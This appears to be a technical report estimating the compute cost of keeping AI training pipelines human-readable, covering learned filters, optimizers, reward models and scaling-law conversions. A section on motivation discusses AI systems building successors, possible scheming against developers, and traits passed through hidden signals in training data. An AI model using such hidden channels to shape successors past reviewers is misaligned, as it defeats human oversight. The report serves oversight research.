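# Estimating the compute cost of keeping AI training pipelines human-readable

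## Learned components in training pipelines and the cost of doing without them

A training pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns raw text into a finished AI model. People write some steps as rules, formulas or code. Other steps, called learned components, are themselves trained networks, such as a classifier that selects which web pages to keep or a model that grades another model's answers. Training sets a learned component's behaviour by adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, which nobody can read the way they would read a program.

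If a regulator or a developer's own safety policy required that people be able to read and check the whole pipeline, the developer would have to remove each learned component or swap in a readable replacement. A readable replacement is the best known rule, formula or program that does the same job and that a person can follow. Developers mostly use learned components because they work better, so the readable pipeline would usually need more computation to produce an equally good model. The legibility tax is the factor by which the computation increases. No developer appears to have trained a large model both ways, so estimates of the tax have to combine results from smaller experiments on single components.

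### One pipeline, from raw text to finished model

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents its pipeline in unusual detail. The raw data came mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which supplied 252.6 billion documents. The team first filtered these with written rules: a blocklist of web addresses, a list of common spam phrases, and limits on length, the share of symbols and internal repetition. The only trained component in this pass was a small classifier that identifies each page's language. This pass left 38.8 billion documents, and ordinary code then removed exact copies, near-copies and repeated boilerplate, leaving 9.7 billion. A person can read these steps, except for the language classifier, and work out what would happen to any given page.

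Rules of this kind let through text that is grammatical but worthless. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, gives gambling pages, advertising and search-engine bait as examples. The common remedy is a quality filter built with fastText, a small, fast text classifier. Li and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained theirs to distinguish chosen "high-quality" reference texts from ordinary web text. The Olmo 3 team did much the same, using instruction data, question-and-answer posts and chat transcripts as the good examples. Neither team wrote down what quality means. The Turkish filter is even further removed from human judgement, because a large language model scored about 6,000 documents, a mid-sized network learned from those scores, and about 480,000 keep-or-discard decisions were then used to train the small classifier used in production.

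Next the developer decides how much of each source to use. The Olmo 3 team trained many tiny models on different blends, fitted a curve to predict how any blend would perform, and chose the blend with the best predicted performance, subject to limits on repetition. This is a borderline case because anyone can read the resulting table of percentages, but the reasons for them are in the trained models.

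The next stage is pretraining, in which the network processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from those before it. After each batch of text, the software computes a gradient, which lists how the error would change if each weight were increased slightly. The optimizer's update rule then uses the gradient to adjust the weights. The simplest rule subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, while the widely used Adam optimizer also uses running averages of past gradients and their squares. Both rules can be written in a few lines of algebra. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small trained network.

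A trained network can also supply the new model's training targets. In distillation, a "student" model learns to match the predictions of a "teacher". *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes distilling two models from larger ones, for a trillion tokens each. The smaller model's training objective weighted the teacher's predictions at 0.9 and the actual next token at 0.1. NVIDIA also used models to translate English documents into Indian languages, producing about 2.8 trillion tokens, of which it used only a small part in this training. For the twelve main languages, one model translated the documents, scored its translations from 0 to 100 and rewrote any that scored below 75. NVIDIA concedes that a model scoring its own translations may favour them.

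The last stage, post-training, turns a text predictor into an assistant. The developer first trains the model on example answers and often on pairs of better and worse ones. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and code, the score, or reward signal, can come from a short program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs a set of tests. No such program exists for essays or advice, so developers use a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses one with 8 billion weights and adds a readable rule that penalizes over-long answers. Reward models can be as large as the models they train. NVIDIA released *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) with a reward model of 550 billion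 weights, the same size as the main model.

### Why anyone would require readability

The demand for readable pipelines comes from AI doing more of the work of building them. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. AI systems have also begun to train other models. In an experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 post-trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the result scored nearly as well on alignment as the version Anthropic released. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how this could develop into a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps align the next and people hand over more of the work each time. The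 plan only works if the first generation is not already scheming against its developers.

People who want to supervise such a process need to understand it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and uses "oversight gap" for the shortfall between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. Automation could narrow this gap, because AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, or widen it, because they produce more work per day and leave fewer people with hands-on knowledge of the system.

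A reviewer can check rules and code by reading them, but cannot check a network's weights that way. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls the problem of credibly showing that a network contains no dangerous mechanism "largely unsolved", even when the weights are public. Good records do not solve this problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), writing about AI agents, separates auditability, which is whether someone can reconstruct what the system did, from legibility, which is whether someone can understand it. A learned filter can be auditable without being legible. The developer can store every document with its score, rerun the filter and get identical results without knowing why one page scored high and the next scored low.

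The best argument for a readability rule is that it lets reviewers catch a fault before training. Suppose the current model builds the quality filter for its successor, and the filter, by accident or design, keeps only text with a certain slant. A careful reviewer has a fair chance of noticing this if the filter is a page of rules, but can only test a network on samples, which may not include the ones that matter. Once such a fault has reached a trained model, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, removing it means training again, and it may never be discovered. Inspecting a learned component's output may not help either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, wrote only number sequences, and a student trained on those numbers acquired the trait. *You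 Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports the same effect for ordinary prose. Training on faithful paraphrases moved students towards the teacher's favourite animal by 11 to 19 percentage points, even where the text contradicted the preference.

The evidence on hidden signals is weaker than it first appeared. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the effect in open models with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights alone. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose workings are not public, so the dispute is unresolved. The traits were also simple, a limitation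 that Nature Asia notes in its summary of the study. Even without hidden signals, the risk of an ordinary biased filter is enough to justify keeping pipelines readable.

The rule makes every training run more expensive, whether or not reviewers find anything. Written rules miss worthless text, and for judging open-ended answers there may be no decent readable substitute for a learned component. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, attributes much of the recent gain in training efficiency to better data, including filtered and synthetic text, though its author is not sure the numbers add up. Learned components are used most heavily in producing this kind of data. A developer that accepted the rule alone would get a weaker model for the same money, so it would always have a reason to abandon the rule. Readable code also doesn't necessarily get read.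 Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Replacing networks with long rulebooks would give reviewers more to read when they already can't get through what they have.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, a weaker requirement than full readability. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research, without AI help, and halt work that depends on it if those people cannot explain it. The audits would take modest effort. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. But the audits explicitly do not require anyone to explain the inside of a network, so a team could presumably pass with a learned filter if it could say how it trained the filter and why. Whether the extra assurance from full readability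 is worth having depends partly on how much compute it takes.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

This report measures that cost in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb puts a language model's training compute at six FLOP per weight per token. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 10^24 FLOP. Developing the base model, before any post-training, took over 90% of the project's compute, so a component that makes pretraining more efficient affects most of the total.

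Loss is the usual measure of how well pretraining has gone, and lower is better. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many positions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39.

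Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and a scaling law is a curve fitted to that fall. The usual form is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and E, A and α are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α is small, so progress is expensive. With α = 0.05, a value chosen here only for illustration, doubling the compute shrinks the part of the loss above E by about 3.4%. Read the other way round, a better data filter that shrinks it by 3.4% has done the work of a doubling.

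Compute can serve as a common unit for comparing methods. Experimenters might report a filter's benefit in benchmark points, an optimizer's in training steps saved and a reward model's in the share of answers that judges prefer. These figures can't be added together, but each result can in principle be converted into a compute multiplier, which is the compute the old method would need to do as well as the new one, divided by the compute the new method needs. Epoch AI's post depicts the multiplier as a shift of the whole performance curve to the left. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the field as a whole. It defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability, and estimates that the compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell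 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is the compute that a fully readable pipeline needs divided by the compute that the unrestricted pipeline needs to reach the same performance. If the unrestricted pipeline needs 100 units and the readable one needs 150, the tax is 1.5. A developer with only 100 units who uses the readable pipeline would get a worse model, roughly the one that the unrestricted pipeline could have produced with 67. A tax of 1 means that readability requires no extra compute. The true tax should not fall below 1, because an unrestricted developer can also use the readable method wherever it is better.

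The phrase "legibility tax" has an older, different meaning. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used it for the accuracy a model loses when its developers train it to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to reduce that loss by having a second model translate finished solutions into checkable form. In this report, the tax is the extra compute needed to keep a training pipeline human-readable.

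The legibility tax is also separate from the cost of making the finished model interpretable. A pipeline with no learned components still ends in a large network that nobody can read. *Constructability*, a proposal on the Alignment Forum, would address this by having language models write the finished AI system as plain code that people could audit. Such a system would have its own cost, which the legibility tax does not include.

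The estimate proceeds in this order:

1. Choose the readable replacement for each learned component. A poor choice inflates the tax.
2. Convert measured gains into compute multipliers, first from differences in loss, then from benchmark scores and reinforcement-learning results, which are harder to convert.
3. Work through the components: optimizers, data filters, then reward models and model-written data. Each gets a component tax, its own multiplier divided by that of its replacement.
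4. Project each figure to the size of run in question. Multipliers can change a great deal with scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI's post describes, the advantage of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, over an older design grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16.
5. Combine the components, allowing for overlap, since two that correct the same fault will save less together than the product of their multipliers suggests.
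6. State the total as a range, translate it into months of delay, and ask which experiments would narrow it.

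## Choosing the readable replacement to compare against

Researchers usually compare a learned component with having none, or with a common default. For example, the headline savings for DataRater, a learned data filter covered in the section on data selection, are relative to unfiltered text. But a developer who had to give up a learned filter would write the best filtering rules they could rather than use unfiltered text. The extra compute required for readability is therefore the difference between the compute needed with those rules and with the learned filter.

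### The component tax

The component tax expresses that gap as a ratio:

component tax = compute multiplier of the learned component ÷ compute multiplier of its readable replacement

Both multipliers must use the same plain baseline. In a hypothetical case, a model trained on raw data needs 100 units of compute to reach some loss. A learned filter with a multiplier of 2.0 reduces this to 50 units, and a set of written rules with a multiplier of 1.7 reduces it to about 59. Replacing the learned filter with the rules raises compute from 50 to 59 units, a tax of 1.18. Someone who took the published 2.0 as the tax would report a 100% increase in compute when the real increase is 18%.

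The result depends heavily on the quality of the rules. If the developer could only write rules worth 1.3, the tax would be 1.54 with the same learned filter. If the rules were worth more than 2.0, the ratio would fall below 1, and the correct tax would be 1.

The division is valid only if the two experiments started from the same data and aimed at the same performance. This is easy to get wrong because developers apply several filters in sequence. The Olmo 3 team, for example, ran its written rules before its fastText classifier. An experiment that removed only the classifier would already compare it with a readable alternative, so the resulting multiplier would be a component tax without any division. Dividing it by the rules' multiplier would count the rules twice.

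Any tested replacement gives an upper limit on the tax, because a better rule may exist. The limit is only useful if the tester worked as hard on the replacement as on the learned component. This is why the section on optimizers compares only against tuned AdamW, the standard formula with carefully chosen settings. Where nobody has tested a replacement, the tax is known only to lie between 1 and the learned component's full multiplier.

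### What counts as readable

Whether a component needs replacing depends on what the rule means by "readable". Any readability rule would exclude a component that exists only as weights, such as the 8-billion-weight reward model in the Rufus-Air recipe, because nobody can follow how it reaches a score.

It is harder to say whether a linear text classifier counts as readable. The classifier gives each word a number and adds the numbers up, so a reviewer can see exactly why one page scored higher than another. FastText is similar. It averages a list of numbers for each word or short phrase and applies one linear step, so a page's raw score is an average of one contribution per word or phrase. A reviewer can trace any single decision, but checking the whole filter is harder because the table of contributions can have hundreds of thousands of entries, none of them chosen by a person.

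AI systems also find or write ordinary code, which a reviewer can check as they would a colleague's. The definition of a readable replacement doesn't depend on who wrote the code. Banning AI-written code outright would be far more drastic. According to figures that Bodkin and colleagues collected, it would exclude most new code at three leading developers.

Finally, a trained network can produce something that people can read, such as the documents that NVIDIA's models translated or the table of data percentages in Olmo 3. Readable output is weaker than readable code, which people can read to work out what a program will do. They can't work out what training on a document will do by reading it. The number sequences in the experiments by Cloud and colleagues looked harmless but still passed on a fondness for owls to the models trained on them. There is also far too much training text for anyone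 to read.

Under a strict rule, people would have to be able to follow every step that shapes the model, whereas under a lenient one, anything they can inspect would qualify.

| Component | Example | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Large reward model | Replace | Replace |
| Small model with readable weights | Linear text classifier | Replace with written rules | Keep and publish the weights |
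| AI-discovered code | Optimizer found by program search | Keep once a person has checked it | Keep |
| Readable output from an unreadable source | Model-written training text | Remove | Keep and check samples |

The choice of rule can determine whether a component's multiplier goes in the numerator or the denominator of the estimate. The strict rule counts a linear classifier as a learned component, so its multiplier goes in the numerator. Under the lenient rule, the same classifier may be the best readable replacement for a larger neural filter, in which case its multiplier goes in the denominator. A figure for the legibility tax is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule it assumes.

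### Turning a learned optimizer into a formula

The most direct way to find out how much a readable rule can recover is to write a formula that imitates a learned component. Zheng, Chen and colleagues did this for learned optimizers in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (2022), using a method called symbolic distillation. They trained a small network to produce weight updates, then ran it on a training task and recorded its input gradients and output updates. A search program mutated candidate formulas, built from operations such as addition, square roots and exponentials, and kept the ones that best reproduced the recorded updates.

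The team did this for six learned optimizers, which it had trained on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. It then used the optimizers and their formulas to train a somewhat deeper network. With the best learned optimizer, the deeper network reached a loss of 0.08, against 0.09 with the matching formula. For three of the others, switching to the formula raised the loss by 0.01 or 0.02. For the one with the most complex behaviour, the loss rose from 0.19 to 0.33. Most of these gaps are smaller than the reported error margins. They also aren't enough to calculate a component tax, because a final loss doesn't show how much longer training with the formula would have taken to reach the same loss.

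The formulas are partly readable. One of them contains a step size that shrinks over time, a weighted sum of the last 20 gradients and functions that limit extreme values, all familiar from hand-designed optimizers. The *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) describes a separate effort to reverse-engineer learned optimizers that found much the same techniques. If learned optimizers mostly use known techniques, a hand-written rule should be able to provide most of their benefit.

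But the method is imprecise. When Zheng and colleagues tested it on Adam, whose formula is known, it returned an approximation with some terms that Adam does not contain. The formula for their best learned optimizer explained 88% of the variation in the network's output. This formula also has a separate fitted coefficient for each of its three inputs at each recent step, so a strict reviewer might class it as a small model with readable weights.

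The formula did have one clear advantage. It needs much less memory than the learned optimizers, which were too heavy to include in the tests on larger networks. After the team retuned its formula on ResNet-50, an image network with 23.5 million weights, the trained network classified 95.40% of a standard set of small images correctly, compared with 95.31% for the best plain gradient descent setting the team tabulated. The margin is narrow, the benchmark is old, and the experiments did not include a language model.

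### Searching for readable code directly

Program search looks for good code from the start, instead of beginning with a network. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, began with AdamW written as a short program. Their software randomly inserted, deleted or changed one line at a time, drawing on 45 mathematical functions. It tested each new program by training a very small model, which took less than 20 minutes on one chip, and made further edits to the better performers. The best programs then had to beat the baseline on tasks 10 and 100 times larger. The search used about 3,000 chip-days, but it needs to be done only once, and a developer can use the result in every later training run. The best of more than two million random programs was still much worse than AdamW, so random guessing would not have worked.

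What came out of the search was not very readable. By the end of a run, about 70% of the lines had no effect on the result. Software could delete those, but the program that remained still contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and some puzzling constants. People did the rest. They removed steps that made no difference to quality, and they recognized that dividing a number by the square root of its own square leaves only its sign. They also saw that two averaging steps could become one. With g for the gradient and v for the stored average, and with rounded constants, the program first computed

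m = 0.1g + 0.9v

and then stored

−0.1g + 1.1m = 0.01g + 0.99v

which is a simple running average. The finished optimizer, Lion, fits on two lines, apart from the learning rate and a standard term that shrinks the weights slightly at each step:

update = sign(0.1g + 0.9m)

new m = 0.01g + 0.99m

Here m is the running average of past gradients. Every weight moves by the same amount, either up or down. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers for language models, calls Lion "compact and interpretable", and almost any readability rule would probably allow it.

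How much compute Lion saves depends on the task. Compared with AdamW, it cut compute by a factor of up to 5 on a large image dataset and 2.3 on an image generator. On two small text collections it was 1.5 to 1.6 times faster with a model of 336 million weights, and on one of them it was twice as fast with 731 million. The advantage disappeared in the test closest to real language-model training. Chen and colleagues trained models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, and found no difference in perplexity, a measure derived from loss, between Lion and Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. The Lion models did slightly better on benchmark tasks, but the team considers perplexity arguably the more reliable measure. A cautious estimate for a large language model would therefore set Lion's multiplier at about 1. The team compared Lion with other formulas, not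 with a neural optimizer, so its results supply only the denominator of the component-tax fraction.

Newer systems have a language model propose the edits. *AlphaEvolve*, a white paper from Google DeepMind, describes one in which Gemini models suggest changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the better versions feed into the next round of suggestions. One of its tasks was to improve the rule that divides a large matrix multiplication into blocks that suit the chip. With the new rule, this operation ran 23% faster on average than with the engineers' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. That is a multiplier of about 1.01 in chip time but no gain in FLOP, because the chip does the same arithmetic in a better order.

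Google's job scheduler is a rare case in which a developer weighed readable code against a learned alternative. AlphaEvolve found a formula of a few lines that decides which machine should take a job, based on how much of the machine's free processing power and memory the job would use. On average, the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Google preferred it to a deep reinforcement learning system because it performed better and because engineers could understand and debug it. If that is right, Google gave up no performance by choosing the readable option. But the AlphaEvolve white paper gives no figures for the rejected system, and job scheduling is not part of a training pipeline.

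Other AlphaEvolve output is readable only to specialists. The system made one operation used to run transformer models 32% faster by editing compiler-generated code. That code exists for debugging, and Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledges that engineers don't usually modify instructions at this level, though human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Beyer (2026), a product manager at Google Cloud, advertises AlphaEvolve as returning "human-readable" code, but that description fits the scheduler much better than the edited compiler-generated code.

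The nanochat experiments are much smaller and easier to inspect. Nanochat is a compact program for training chat models by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In March 2026 he had an AI agent try to improve it, a set-up he calls autoresearch. As Schmid explains in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the agent could edit only one file, each trial trained a model for five minutes, and the system kept a change only if the score improved. The agent ran about 700 trials in two days. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog post that retells Karpathy's account, reports about 20 useful changes.

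The agent had worked on a 12-layer model, but its changes also helped a 24-layer one. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the changes cut the time eight chips needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a multiplier of 1.12 in chip time. The faster run used 8.7 tokens per weight, down from 9.5 in the previous record. If the FLOP per token stayed the same, the multiplier in FLOP is about 1.09. People can read all of these changes, since each is an edit to ordinary code. One added a scaling factor that Karpathy had overlooked. The project already considers readability, since it can reject a faster version if the code is "gnarly" or bloated.

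This is weak evidence. Schmid points out that it was not a controlled study, and METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, counts both autoresearch and AlphaEvolve as anecdotes. Fortune (2026) reported that some critics said Karpathy had done little more than rediscover part of AutoML, the automated search for better models that large companies have used for years. Karpathy replied that some of those older methods were far less powerful.

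The gains from AlphaEvolve and autoresearch do not add to the legibility tax. A readable pipeline could use the same code, so the gains would appear in both pipelines and cancel out. Only a ban on AI-discovered code would change that, in which case the nanochat edits would have a component tax of about 1.1. These projects do give some indication of how quickly AI systems can improve readable code, which matters for any forecast of the tax.

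### Whether today's replacement will keep up

A replacement chosen today may understate the future gap, because developers can improve a learned component by training it on more data with more compute, while a written rule stays as it is until someone finds a better one. If the learned filter from the invented case were worth 3.0 in a few years and the rules were still worth 1.7, the tax would have grown from 1.18 to 1.76. The gap could widen further if better learned components are also more complicated, because complicated behaviour is harder to capture in a short formula. The results from Zheng and colleagues weakly support this. The most complex of their learned optimizers lost the most when translated into a formula, although that is a single case with wide error margins.

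However, AI systems can also search for better rules, and this search is getting faster. Google's engineers used to spend months tuning the kind of rule that AlphaEvolve improved in days. If a similar search raised the written filter to 2.5 while the learned one reached 3.0, the tax would be 1.2, almost the same as today.

A developer can also steer the search towards code that people can follow. AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade each program's simplicity, then favour simpler programs or discard the others. *OPTScientist* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents look for optimizers within a restricted language that makes each program declare what it stores and how it updates the weights. The language is restricted partly because unrestricted searches tend to produce code that is hard to audit. Simplifying the result afterwards may not make training slower. The company Prime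 Intellect had AI agents compete in an optimizer speed contest and remove parts of their best entries one at a time. The most thorough round shortened the record by about 20 training steps because some of the parts had been slowing training, though the agents also retuned some settings in that round.

The reply is convincing for optimizers and low-level code, where an automatic test can score a candidate within minutes. But even there, a rule that does best on a tiny model may fail on a large one. In half of the Lion searches, the programs began to overfit the small test tasks early on, and *Navigating LLM Valley* warns that optimizers found this way need especially careful checks at larger sizes. For a quality filter, the search would have to train a model on the data kept by each candidate set of rules, which is slower but feasible.

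Reward models are the hardest case because no automatic test can determine whether an essay is good. The search would need scores from either a great many human judgements or another learned model. With a learned model, it could at best produce a readable imitation of that model's scoring, including its mistakes. None of the searches described above attempted to replace a reward model.

An estimate for a future training run should therefore give two figures for each component. The first assumes that the readable replacement stays at its current multiplier while the learned component improves. The second assumes that both improve at the same rate, so the compute overhead stays the same. The second figure is more plausible for optimizers, but the first is safer for reward models until someone shows that a search can find a decent rule.

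## Converting a difference in loss into a compute multiplier

Experiments on pretraining components usually produce two losses, one for the old method and one for the new. The gap between them is hard to judge because the same drop in loss takes far more compute at some levels than at others. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a study of removing capabilities from language models, gives the example of a nearly random model, which needs much less data and compute to get from a loss of 10 to 9 than a good model does to get from 3 to 2. Converting the gap into a compute multiplier solves this problem.

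### Fitting the baseline's curve and inverting it

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train the baseline and the new method at several compute budgets, tuning the settings of each separately.
2. Fit L = E + A × C^(−α) to the baseline's final losses.
3. Take the loss that the new method reached with compute C, and use the curve to find how much compute the baseline would need to reach it.
4. Divide that figure by C.

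Step 1 requires finished runs. Towards the end of training, developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and the loss falls quickly as they do so. A model halfway through a long run is therefore worse than one from a finished run of half the length. Doing a separate run at every budget takes a lot of compute, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a method that takes less. The experimenters keep the learning rate steady in one long run. At chosen points, they branch off a copy and train it further while quickly lowering its learning rate. Each branch gives a valid final loss.

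The baseline also has to use the right model size for each compute budget, since a model that is too large or too small makes the baseline look worse than it is. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), a study of optimizers, fits the curve only to runs that reach a lower loss than every run that used less compute. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) averages five runs with different random seeds before selecting the best points.

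The curve in step 2 has three unknown constants, and experimenters rarely have many runs to fit them. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses six runs, which it says are barely enough to determine all three constants. One remedy is to assume that E is the same for every method. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), which tests a change to the connections between a network's layers at four model sizes, does this and fits A and the exponent separately for each method. This is reasonable if the methods train on the same text and split it into tokens in the same way, because E reflects how unpredictable the text is.

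Step 3 is algebra. Rearranging the scaling law gives the compute needed for any loss:

C = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

Suppose the baseline reaches loss L with compute C, and the new method reaches L − d with the same compute. The baseline would need (A / (L − d − E))^(1/α) to get there. Dividing this by C cancels A and leaves the multiplier:

m = (1 − d / (L − E))^(−1/α)

The fraction d / (L − E) is the share of the removable loss that the new method removes. Because α is small, the power −1/α greatly amplifies this share.

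In published conversions, small differences in loss also correspond to much larger differences in compute. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated passages in the training text raised the loss by 2 to 4%, equivalent to wasting 19 to 33% of the compute. In *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, the new design lowered the loss of the largest model by 2.7%, and its average compute multiplier across the four model sizes was 1.58.

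### A worked example

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a standard web-text dataset to measure how much various inventions had improved training. For their modern transformer, they found E = 1.9, A = 86.2 and α = 0.093, with C in FLOP.

At 10^18 FLOP this curve gives a loss of 3.73, which is 1.83 above E. A component that lowers the loss by 0.02 removes 1.1% of the removable part, so

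m = (1 − 0.02 / 1.83)^(−1/0.093) ≈ 1.13

At 10^22 FLOP the loss is 2.68, only 0.78 above E. The same drop of 0.02 removes 2.6% of that 0.78 and is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.32. As a check, doubling compute at this scale lowers the loss by about 0.048, so a drop of 0.02 is about two fifths of a doubling, and 2^0.4 is also 1.32.

The second figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million weights and were trained on 40 tokens per weight, so by the six-FLOP rule the largest run used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The first figure is for about 5 times that much compute, and the second is for about 50,000 times. The 1.32 illustrates the arithmetic and is not evidence that a real component would save this much compute in a large run.

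It is easy to measure a drop in loss of 0.02 in a small run and wrongly assume the same drop in a large one. In the example, a method with a constant multiplier of 1.13 would lower loss by 0.02 at 10^18 FLOP but by only about 0.0085 at 10^22. If the drop stayed at 0.02, the multiplier would be growing with scale, and an experimenter would have to demonstrate that growth.

### The multiplier as a function of compute

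Since a multiplier can change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C), such that training with the new method on compute C / f(C) matches training with the old method on compute C. If f(10^22) = 2, for instance, the new method needs 5 × 10^21 FLOP to match the old method at 10^22 FLOP.

This definition starts from the old method's budget, whereas the formula for m starts from the new method's. In the worked example, the new method used 10^22 FLOP and the old one would have needed 1.32 × 10^22 FLOP, so strictly f(1.32 × 10^22) = 1.32. The distinction hardly matters when f changes slowly, but it can matter for large multipliers, where the two budgets are far apart.

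To find f over a whole range of budgets, the experimenter fits a second curve to the new method's losses and compares the two curves. *SNOO* (2025), which tests an addition to existing optimizers, takes its compute factors from a pair of fitted curves in this way. If both curves have the same E and α, the multiplier is constant:

f = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α)

If the exponents differ, f rises or falls with compute, and the section on projecting multipliers takes up that case.

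*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* reports almost identical exponents for three optimizers, about 0.05, so the compute multiplier between them is nearly constant. To reach a loss of 2.635, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon, a newer optimizer. Refitting the curves to 500 random resamples of the runs gave an interval of 1.49 to 1.63. This interval reflects the scatter of the runs around the curve, but not poor tuning, which can shift all the runs of one method in the same direction.

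### How errors carry through

The conversion amplifies errors as well as gains. On the fitted curve at 10^22 FLOP, an error of 0.005 in the measured drop in loss changes the multiplier by about 7%. The table shows how the multiplier changes if the measured drop is 0.02 but the true drop is slightly smaller or larger.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above E | Multiplier if drop is 0.015 | If 0.020 | If 0.025 |
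|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.83 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| 10^20 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 10^22 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 1.32 | 1.42 |

Errors of this size are hard to avoid even in careful work. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared eleven optimizers, tuning each optimizer one setting at a time. They accepted a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and they treated any configuration within 0.0064 of the best as close to optimal. On the curve above, those tolerances correspond to about 4% and 9% of compute at 10^22 FLOP, so a component tax of 1.05 would be indistinguishable from no tax.

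Careless tuning can cause a much larger error. Wen and colleagues give an example in which changing only the batch size and the length of the warm-up (the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises) lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. That drop of 0.035 is larger than the gain in the worked example. An experimenter who tuned the new method but left the baseline at its first settings could report a large multiplier even if the new component had no effect.

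The curve's constants are another source of error. Chinchilla, a widely used scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, has an exponent of 0.154. If α were 0.154 and the loss above E stayed at 0.78, the 1.32 would fall to just under 1.19. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Chinchilla's exponent is based on different text and a different tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Their own exponent of 0.093 is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 in a later replication that used their tokenizer.

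However, borrowing only the exponent is a mistake, because the constants in a fit depend on one another. The Chinchilla law has its own E of 1.69 and predicts a loss only about 0.45 above that at 10^22 FLOP. With all of its constants, a drop of 0.02 corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.35, close to the original 1.32. The multiplier for a small drop depends mainly on the slope of the curve, which is proportional to α × (L − E), and the two laws have similar slopes at this scale. The agreement is partly luck, since a drop of 0.02 on one text collection isn't equivalent to a drop of 0.02 on another.

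E matters less than it seems, for the same reason. The replication's estimates of E ranged from 1.68 to 2.01. Raising E alone from 1.69 to 2.01 changes the result of the worked example from 1.25 to 1.39. If α is also adjusted to keep the curve's loss and slope the same at 10^17 FLOP, which is inside the measured range, the results only range from 1.29 to 1.35. Gundlach and colleagues also found that their total gains were much less sensitive to E than to the difference in exponents.

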